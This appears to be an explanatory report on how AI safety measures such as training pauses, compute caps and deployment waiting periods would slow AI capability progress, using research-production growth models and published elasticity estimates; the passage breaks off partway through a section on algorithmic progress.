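# How safety measures change the pace of AI capability progress

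## What drives AI progress and where safety measures touch it

AI safety measures are steps that companies and governments take to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some also change how fast the systems gain new abilities. A pause in training is meant to slow progress, and a rule that engineers must test a model before they use it can slow progress as a side effect. The size of the effect is hard to work out because progress depends on several inputs, and a measure usually affects only one or two of them while companies and their rivals adjust the others.

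The idea of deliberately slowing AI drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the signatories asked for a six-month halt to training anything more capable. In July 2026, employees of the US frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed a second letter asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counted more than 1,300 employee signatories.

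In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He now wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

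"Pacing" has no settled meaning in this debate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe it as companies moving effort away from the riskiest research once automation passes a danger threshold. A company could move its effort in this way and barely change when AIs above a given capability level appear.

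### The inputs

A company builds a large model by running a learning procedure over a huge body of data on many thousands of chips. The computing power used in this run is called training compute. Before the final run, researchers test ideas on a smaller scale, which uses experiment compute. Companies use much more experiment compute than training compute. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, final training runs account for only about 10 percent of the compute that companies use for research and development.

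The next input is researchers, who choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Another is data, which now includes reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic grading) as well as text. The newest input is help from AI models, which write research code, run experiments and increasingly suggest what to try. This automated AI research and development (R&D) lets each model speed up work on the next.

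The closest outside look at this last input is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, that most of the speed-up came from AI, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders will find the evidence hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,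 research group says*.

Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any measure that slows AI development must either reduce one of these inputs or make the company use its inputs less efficiently. Their example of the second kind is a ban on "neuralese", which is reasoning in a model's internal codes instead of readable words. If such codes work better than words, giving them up makes the model less capable. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning the capability, time or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer.

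Growth in inputs also faces limits unrelated to safety measures. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2 times a year, but estimated that each further tenfold increase in scale adds around a year between the start of a project and its deployment. The effect of a restriction therefore has to be judged against a baseline in which growth may already be slowing.

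### How a company divides its compute

A company can use the same chips to serve customers, train models or test safety ideas. Larsen and Dean illustrate what a public disclosure might look like with an invented company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities, which would include most safety research. The rest runs classifiers that screen for misuse or sits idle. They then reallocate the same total compute so that capability research drops to 19 percent, serving customers rises to 51 percent and research with little effect on capabilities rises to 11 percent.

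The effect of such a shift depends on what counts as capability compute. Larsen and Dean count all compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, including the company's internal use of its own coding agents for capability work. They admit that there is no precise definition and that many jobs are borderline. For example, a safety experiment may teach researchers something that also makes the next model stronger.

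### Measuring progress

More compute is one way to a better model. The other is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a company trains with ten times the compute and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, credits a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra with converting algorithmic progress into compute in this way.

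Effective compute measures the inputs to a model, while two other measures track the capabilities that result. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with about 126 for GPT-4. The Indian Express reported that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the index, found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

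METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

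Forecasters often work with milestones instead of scores. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) defines two that recur in the AI Futures Project's models. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best humans at AI research and so fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

### The safety measures and what they touch

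Seven kinds of measure recur in proposals and in practice.

| Measure | What it requires | Input it touches directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Developers stop training, or stop training above some level, for a set time | Training compute |
| Compute cap | A company keeps its compute for some purpose, such as capability research, below a limit | Training compute, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI assistants |
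| Waiting period (deployment lag) | A company lets an interval pass between building a model and using it for AI research | Help from AI |
| Release delay | A company holds a finished model back from the public but may use it internally | None inside the company; rivals get its outputs later |
| Evaluation before training or release | A model must pass tests before the next step | Staff time, some compute and the calendar |
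| Restricted access | Only chosen users get a model or some of its abilities, or the company hides part of its output | None inside the company; outsiders lose AI help and data |
| Export control | A government bars sales of advanced chips to certain countries | Compute of companies abroad |

The waiting period is the newest of these. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days at first, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. He would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

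An evaluation can slow development very little or a great deal, depending on what happens after a failure. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints where a model that reaches a capability threshold can't advance without evidence of specific safety properties. If developers have the evidence ready, testing delays them by a few days. If nobody knows how to produce it, the checkpoint becomes a pause of unknown length. Amodei prefers these thresholds to compute caps, but Lifland disagrees.

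A limit on the size of individual training runs leaves researchers free to improve their methods. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends capping total research compute, with the limit on training runs as a backstop.

### Indirect channels

A measure also works through the responses that it sets off:

- Reallocated compute: chips that a company may not use for one purpose go to another, which may be customer service, safety research or a different route to the same capabilities.
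- Movement of talent: researchers may shift to safety work inside the company, or leave for a rival that has not slowed down.
- Diffusion to rivals: followers learn from a leader's published ideas, from theft, and through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so a slower leader gives them less to copy, as Lifland and colleagues point out.
- Induced efficiency: researchers who are short of an input look harder for ways to do without it, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that scarcity makes laboratories more inventive overall, since those with more compute can run more experiments.
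- Competitive response: when one company holds back, its rivals can win its customers and investors, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.
- Feedback through automated AI R&D: if today's model helps to build the next one, whatever holds up the first also holds up the second, and the loss can compound.

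Competition need not always push towards speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, objects to the habit of treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. He argues that when both sides fear catastrophe enough, each may prefer to go slowly if the other does too. He grants that this fails when one side does not believe in the danger.

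### Which frontier slows down

Companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, Fist and Khan write, so the most capable model is often not publicly available. This gap can distort measurements of progress that rely on public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that, based on Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that the case for a steady rate fails once the company's unreleased models are included. A release delay could also mislead, because the public frontier would slow while internal progress continued as before.

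Epoch estimates that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds roughly two months because US companies hold their best models back for longer. This gap limits how long a leader acting alone can slow down to work on safety before followers catch up. Carlsmith calls using a head start this way "burning a lead."

### Delay, slowdown and the proportional assumption

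A delay moves a milestone later by a fixed time, while a slowdown lowers the rate of progress for as long as it lasts. Suppose one milestone is 24 months away and another is 48. A six-week delay moves them to about 25.5 and 49.5 months. A slowdown that cuts the rate by 10 percent throughout moves them to 26.7 and 53.3 months, so it pushes the later milestone back twice as far. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a delay as shifting a curve to the right and a slowdown as stretching it, and argues that only stretching gives people more time at the capability levels where preparation is most useful.

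Developers may also recover part of the lost time once a restriction on training ends. While training is held back, chips still improve and researchers still find better methods. This unused potential is called an overhang, and developers can later draw on it to progress faster than they otherwise would have.

Cutting an input by 10 percent makes AI progress 10 percent slower if the elasticity of research speed with respect to that input, the percentage change in speed that follows a one percent change in the input, happens to equal one. A six-week halt delays a milestone by six weeks only if everything the milestone depends on stops together and no overhang builds up in the meantime. Everyday talk about slowing AI tends to skip these complications and assume that the effect is proportional in both cases.

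In models of AI development, a pause can delay progress by much less or much more than its own length. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days if other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulate a waiting period in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they share its assumptions about how much each input matters.

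## Growth models and the effect of cutting a research input

Estimates like these build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. According to the AI Futures Project, two earlier forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, use equations from the same family to calculate how research inputs improve software.

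### The research production function

The technology in question is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which rises tenfold when developers need only a tenth of the compute for the same capability. The equation gives the growth rate of A, written g:

g = R / A^β

R is research effort, the combined output of the people, chips and AI assistants working on better methods. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth that a fixed research effort produces. If β is 0, past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that ideas get harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

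In the simplest version, research effort depends only on experiment compute, written E:

R = E^λ

The exponent λ is the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute. When λ is 0.4, ten times the compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort.

For growth to stay steady, research effort must rise exactly as fast as the difficulty term A^β. This fixes the long-run growth rate:

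long-run g = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives progress, but inputs must keep growing to sustain a steady rate of progress. If a company froze its inputs, the growth rate of A would fall towards zero.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold. It is easiest to add such rates in orders of magnitude, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude and 3.5-fold growth is 0.54, so effective compute grows by 1.24 orders of magnitude a year. (All the figures in this example are arithmetic.)

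With an elasticity of 0.4, halving experiment compute reduces research effort to 0.5^0.4, or 76 percent of its former level, so algorithmic progress slows by 24 percent. Training compute grows as before, so the total falls from 1.24 to about 1.11 orders of magnitude a year. This is a slowdown of about 11 percent, compared with 50 percent under the proportional assumption.

Halving training compute works differently, because effective compute is proportional to training compute. The company immediately loses 0.30 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At a growth rate of 1.24 orders of magnitude a year, it needs about three months to make up the loss, and the delay doesn't grow if training compute then increases as fast as before.

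These results depend on the 3.5-fold figure, and published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, halving experiment compute slows total progress by 14 percent at first, and halving training compute delays it by about two months.

### One-off cuts and lasting cuts

The 24 percent slowdown in algorithmic progress doesn't last if experiment compute goes back to growing at its old rate. Because researchers have made less progress, they have used up fewer of the easy ideas, so the difficulty term is lower than it would have been and growth recovers. The company's algorithms still remain a fixed amount behind where they would have been.

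A lasting cut in the growth rate of compute has the opposite pattern. Nothing changes on the first day, because the company still has the same chips. The shortfall then builds up, and algorithmic progress settles at a permanently lower rate. The table shows the effects of both cuts, assuming that experiment compute is the only research input that grows and that it grew fivefold a year before the cut. β must then be about 0.51 to match algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year.

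| Years after the cut | Change in algorithmic progress if experiment compute halves once | Change if the growth rate of experiment compute halves for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24% | 0% |
| 1 | −14% | −22% |
| 2 | −8% | −32% |
| 5 | −1% | −44% |
| Long run | 0% | −50% |

(Arithmetic from the equations above.)

In the terms used for milestones, the one-off cut results in a delay and the lasting cut in a slowdown. A company that loses half its compute, for both training and experiments, in a one-off cut falls one doubling time behind. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months, so the delay is about five months.

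The effect of a freeze on compute growth therefore depends heavily on when it starts. In one run of the AI Futures Model, AI systems fully automate coding in 2030. Stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays that milestone to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031, because the freeze has little time to slow progress before the milestone.

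### When progress is proportional to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe conditions under which a version of the proportional assumption holds. They studied how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. There are good reasons to expect such a slowdown. For instance, Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer to expand in tenfold steps and look at the returns before paying for the next step.

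In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the Jones equation, with experiment compute as the only research input. The argument relies mainly on two observations from 2019 to 2025, that the time horizon grew at a constant rate and that compute grew at a roughly constant rate.

The first part gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

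where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. In the long run, algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If the company also keeps a fixed split between training and experiments, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and the equation reduces to

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has stayed constant as models have grown, because otherwise the equation couldn't hold while compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates. If γ remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

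They tested the claim about γ on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A is fixed while compute varies. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95 percent once they corrected for some models' inefficient ratio of data to size.

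This support is fairly weak because it comes from two families and 30 data points, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat it as decisive.

The model's forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth continues at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI systems that can complete one-month tasks half of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, one-month tasks arrive seven years later than the past trend would suggest. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period. If γ falls as models grow, as the flattening may indicate, the delays are longer still. For one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, the delay rises from two years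 to seven.

The proportionality applies to growth rates, so it doesn't imply that a company with half as much compute progresses half as fast. Halving compute once and then growing it at the normal rate only delays progress. The proportionality also assumes that the company doesn't reduce the effect of the cut by moving compute between training and experiments.

The model leaves out both human and AI labour. Adding human researchers changes little. With plausible values for OpenAI, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Leaving out AI labour matters more, because it means better AI can't speed up the search for better algorithms, so progress always needs more chips. That rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the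 assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a takeoff begins.

The assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI help.

### Adding AI help to the equation

Cunningham and colleagues include the loop that Whitfill and colleagues leave out, in which better models speed up research. Write κ (kappa) for the percentage by which research effort rises, through this loop, when A rises by one percent. With compute and staff held fixed, growth then varies as

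g ∝ A^(κ − β)

If κ is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than AI help improves, and progress fades unless someone adds compute or people. If κ is larger, progress speeds up by itself, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. From a rough calibration, they estimate that AI development is currently below that threshold but moving towards it.

How a setback's effect changes over time depends on the sign of κ − β. Suppose a company's algorithms are 10 percent behind where they would have been, with compute and staff fixed. If κ is smaller than β, the algorithms improve a little faster than they would have from the higher level, and the percentage gap narrows. If κ is larger, they improve more slowly and the gap widens. The delay in months stays the same in either case, because the company passes through the same stages later. But when progress is accelerating,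 a rival that didn't stop gains more capability in each of those months.

Lowering research effort by a constant factor doesn't change κ or β. Similarly, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that in its simplest model, raising the baseline productivity of research speeds up progress without changing whether progress amplifies itself. A constant-factor cut would therefore slow a takeoff without preventing one. The paper also finds that when companies share improvements, progress across the industry can amplify itself even if no single company's does, so limiting one company may not stop this.

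Revenue creates a second, slower feedback loop, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. A company that holds a model back from customers may therefore have less compute for research later.

### Cutting compute tenfold

Halving an input is mild compared with some proposals. Researchers have adapted the AI Futures Model to estimate how much slower a takeoff would be if a company had a tenth of the R&D compute, meaning compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs combined. They compare two companies that reach the same milestone. One freezes its compute and staff at that point, while the other has its compute cut to a tenth and then frozen. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

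The usual definition of effective compute fails when compute drops suddenly, so the model had to be changed first. Many forecasting models multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its current algorithms. If the cut is represented by reducing that accumulated total tenfold, the company instantly loses most of its capability, even though it still has its best model. If the total is instead kept and grows more slowly, each new algorithm counts as improving training runs that finished years ago, as if using it required no compute.

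The adapted model applies algorithmic efficiency only to new training. The cut then plays out in stages:

1. The company trains with a tenth of the compute, so its capability at first grows ten times more slowly.
2. Its researchers keep finding better algorithms, though also more slowly, and each improvement makes the remaining training compute go further. Growth in capability partly recovers.
3. Eventually capability grows only as fast as algorithms improve. The final slowdown depends on how much the cut has slowed the search for algorithms.

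The last stage has a further cost. To reach a given capability with a tenth of the hardware, the company needs better algorithms than its better-equipped counterpart had at the same point. It has already used up more of the easy ideas. If r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, the slowdown N comes to

N = (r × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

The slowdown, N, rises from r when β is close to zero to the full factor of ten when β is so large that algorithms hardly improve. With r at 2.5 and β at 0.51, as in the worked example, N is about 4, while a β of 1.7 gives about 6 (arithmetic). A tenfold cut thus slows progress by less than a factor of ten, but by much more than the factor of 2.5 that the fall in research effort alone would suggest.

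Several simplifications bias the estimate in different directions. The model cuts experiments, AI researchers and training by the same proportion, whereas a real company would protect whatever mattered most, which would make the slowdown smaller. It also treats training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes have to start again, for example to adopt a new architecture, and this delays a company with little compute far more. The estimate also depends on the elasticity of research effort, which comes partly from polling AI researchers, staying constant across a tenfold change. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are improving now. The timing of the cut matters somewhat too, and the estimated slowdown falls to about five times if the cut comes two years before coding is automated.

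Both companies in the comparison have frozen inputs. If the first could keep buying chips, as companies do today, the gap between them would be larger.

### Whether researchers can replace lost compute

So far, the equations have treated compute as the main input to research. A company that loses compute still has its researchers, and increasingly its AI assistants, who could design better experiments or learn more from small ones. Economists describe this trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For experiment compute E and labour L, human or AI, it is

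R = [α E^ρ + (1 − α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α (alpha) is the weight on compute and ρ (rho) measures how well the inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is above zero, either input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, research requires both, and the scarcer input limits progress however much there is of the other.

The effect of a limit on compute depends heavily on how easily labour can substitute for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when AI that can fully replace human researchers would set off explosive growth in algorithms on fixed hardware. If labour substitutes easily for compute, this happens whenever λ, here the elasticity of discovery with respect to combined research effort, is larger than β. If the two are complements, it happens only when β is below zero,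 meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. A cap on research compute would therefore only slow a takeoff if labour substitutes easily for compute, but would put an upper limit on research effort if the two are complements.

Four values of ρ illustrate what the formula implies for a cut, assuming that compute and labour have equal weight and that research effort is 100 percent before the cut.

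| ρ | Research effort after halving compute | Research effort after a tenfold cut | Labour needed to make up for halving | Labour needed to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 32% | 2 times as much | 10 times as much |
| −0.2 | 70% | 28% | 2.2 times | 81 times |
| −0.4 | 69% | 24% | 2.6 times | No amount is enough |
| −1 | 67% | 18% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

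(Arithmetic from the CES formula.)

The first column of results hardly varies, so the value of ρ matters little if a company loses half its compute and doesn't try to compensate. But ρ determines whether the company can compensate with more labour, which for an AI company means running more copies of its models. A company could make up for a tenfold cut in compute with ten times the labour if ρ is zero, but no amount of labour would be enough if ρ is −0.4.

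There is no agreed elasticity of substitution for AI research. Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from their data depending on how they counted compute. Economists estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4), but manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

Labour can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run adds labour to the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable shrinks the share that only humans can do. If that share stays large, extra copies of an AI help little. The paper excludes bottlenecks in experiment compute by design, so it can't show whether chips or human researchers run short first.

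### The dispute over the formula

Some researchers doubt that the CES formula is useful this far from present conditions. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how fast research could go with unlimited labour and today's compute. With equal weights, a ρ of −1 allows at most twice the present speed, −0.4 about six times, −0.2 about 32 times and −0.1 about 1,000 times. A limit of six times would mean that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers, free to redesign experiments and improve software, could make progress only six times as fast as today's staff. Forethought finds any limit below ten implausible and thinks that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

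The economic studies behind the lower values also have limits. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while a software takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. They also mostly look at the short run, before firms have time to reorganise around the newly plentiful input. AI researchers that think quickly might make that adjustment within weeks.

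The formula looks worse when applied to a hypothetical company with today's chips but only one researcher, who has ordinary ability and works at a tenth of the usual speed. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that adding any number of brilliant colleagues would make this company at most about six times faster. Real AI companies are obviously far more than six times faster than that one person would be.

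The result is absurd partly because of the weights. Equal weights suit a company that would gain about as much from more chips as from more researchers. Today's companies seem to be roughly in that position, since they spend heavily on both. The lone researcher couldn't use the chips already there, so labour should get nearly all the weight in that case.

History provides stronger evidence against the view that compute and labour are strong complements. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while the number of people working at the frontier has grown by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them.

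Defenders of the formula can answer that it should count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models have grown about as fast as the supply of chips. The number of such experiments a company can run has therefore not grown the way its compute has, and the formula fits the record much better when it counts them. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if they were the bottleneck. Researchers may have learned to draw conclusions from smaller experiments.

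The formula's real mistake may be that it treats compute and labour symmetrically. In one alternative, more compute always speeds up research because a company can run larger experiments with the same staff, but the gain from more labour levels off once nobody can design the experiments any better. Under a compute cap, AI researchers would then make up for some of a company's lost chips at first, but for very little after that.

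## Estimates of how much compute, researchers and AI assistance matter

To predict the effect of a restriction, the growth equations require values for the elasticities. Researchers have estimated these by asking experts, studying how companies spend their money, retraining small models and, most recently, going through Anthropic's internal records. Nobody has measured them by taking compute or staff away from a working AI company.

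### Interviews and surveys

The AI Futures Project draws on interviews with AI researchers and surveys of them. Its forecasters estimate that ten times the experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold if nothing else changed. They think that 100 times the parallel coding labour, meaning more programmers or AI agents working side by side at the same speed, would only double it. To convert such estimates into elasticities, divide the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the increase in the input:

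experiment compute: log 2.5 / log 10 = 0.40

parallel coding labour: log 2 / log 100 = 0.15

Halving coding labour then costs about 10 percent of research effort (arithmetic), less than half the loss from halving experiment compute.

The labour figure covers only coding. If the company also had 100 times as many people choosing and interpreting experiments, the forecasters would raise the gain from twofold to perhaps threefold, which gives an elasticity of 0.24. They don't estimate a larger gain because they think the quality of researchers matters much more than the number.

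Experiment compute has also been growing about threefold a year, compared with twofold for staff. The forecasters combine these growth rates with the elasticities and attribute roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort to experiment compute. A company that stopped buying chips would therefore slow down more than one that stopped hiring.

These are guesses about situations that none of the respondents has experienced. Other guesses are similar. The survey behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, implies an elasticity of 0.43 for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes 0.5 in its model of pacing, which means that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The agreement is only weak evidence that the guesses are right, because people who build these models tend to know each other's numbers.

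The elasticity for compute will probably rise as AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the compute that runs experiments from the compute that runs AI assistants, and a general cut reduces both. By one rough estimate, a company with a fixed human staff would make algorithmic progress about half as fast if it lost four-fifths of its compute. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would also remove most of the researchers, and progress would slow about 3.5-fold. That is an elasticity of 0.78, much closer to the proportional assumption.

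AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has asked them how much less progress there would have been in the past with half the researcher effort, half the funding, half the data or half the gains in hardware. Under the proportional assumption, the answer would be "half as much" each time. The answers are hard to convert into elasticities because halving researcher effort reduces the level of an input, while halving hardware gains reduces an input's growth, and the two have different effects over time.

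### What company spending implies

Economists often infer elasticities from budgets instead. If a company spends well, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same gain. If the inputs also combine in the simplest way (a ρ of zero in the CES formula), each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method for research in general. Labour makes up around 70 percent of R&D spending in US data, which gives an elasticity of 0.7 for cognitive labour and 0.3 for all physical inputs.

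That is far above 0.15, but it covers all the thinking done in all kinds of R&D, where chips usually take up a much smaller share of the budget than they do at an AI company.

Whitfill and Wu were the first to use AI companies' own data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and labour. This is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers' wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. It is high if a company can easily replace researchers with compute, and close to zero if the company needs them in fixed proportions.

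The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and filled gaps in the wage data with job advertisements and salary websites. They used cloud providers' rental rates as the price of compute. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

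Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labour at 2.58, which implies that the two are good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

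The reversal comes from two price trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages and took up a growing share of spending, as one would expect if companies were replacing labour with it. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute while the price of these experiments rose, they presumably couldn't replace it with labour.

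| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute costs | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Values above one indicate substitutes and values below one indicate complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. However, the 0.89 is below one, while the other values in its column are above one.

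The assumption about research compute is a serious weakness. The assumed fraction of one-third looks far too low given the estimate that final training runs take only about 10 percent of R&D compute. In the raw-compute version, this error matters little if the true fraction stayed constant. In the other version, the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no variation in the input being studied. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong", but they give a reason not to dismiss it. Adding training compute to the calculation completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if the raw-compute version is correct.

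The effect of a compute cap depends heavily on σ. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights on the two inputs, a company that lost nine-tenths of its research compute could make up for it with about 2.5 times as much labour (own calculation). With σ at zero, no amount of labour would help. A company short of experiments would lose half its research effort if it lost half its experiments, so the proportional assumption would hold exactly for research effort. But if a cap shrank the largest training runs and the research budget by the same proportion, a company could run as many near-frontier experiments, as Whitfill and Wu define them, as before, because each one would be smaller.

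### Whether better algorithms depend on scale

The growth equations treat training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate sources of progress and multiply them together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the two are in fact separate. They started from other researchers' estimate that algorithms for pretraining language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

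Their first method was ablation: removing one improvement from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needs to perform equally well. They did this with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements they removed had each saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage over the older type of network, called an LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

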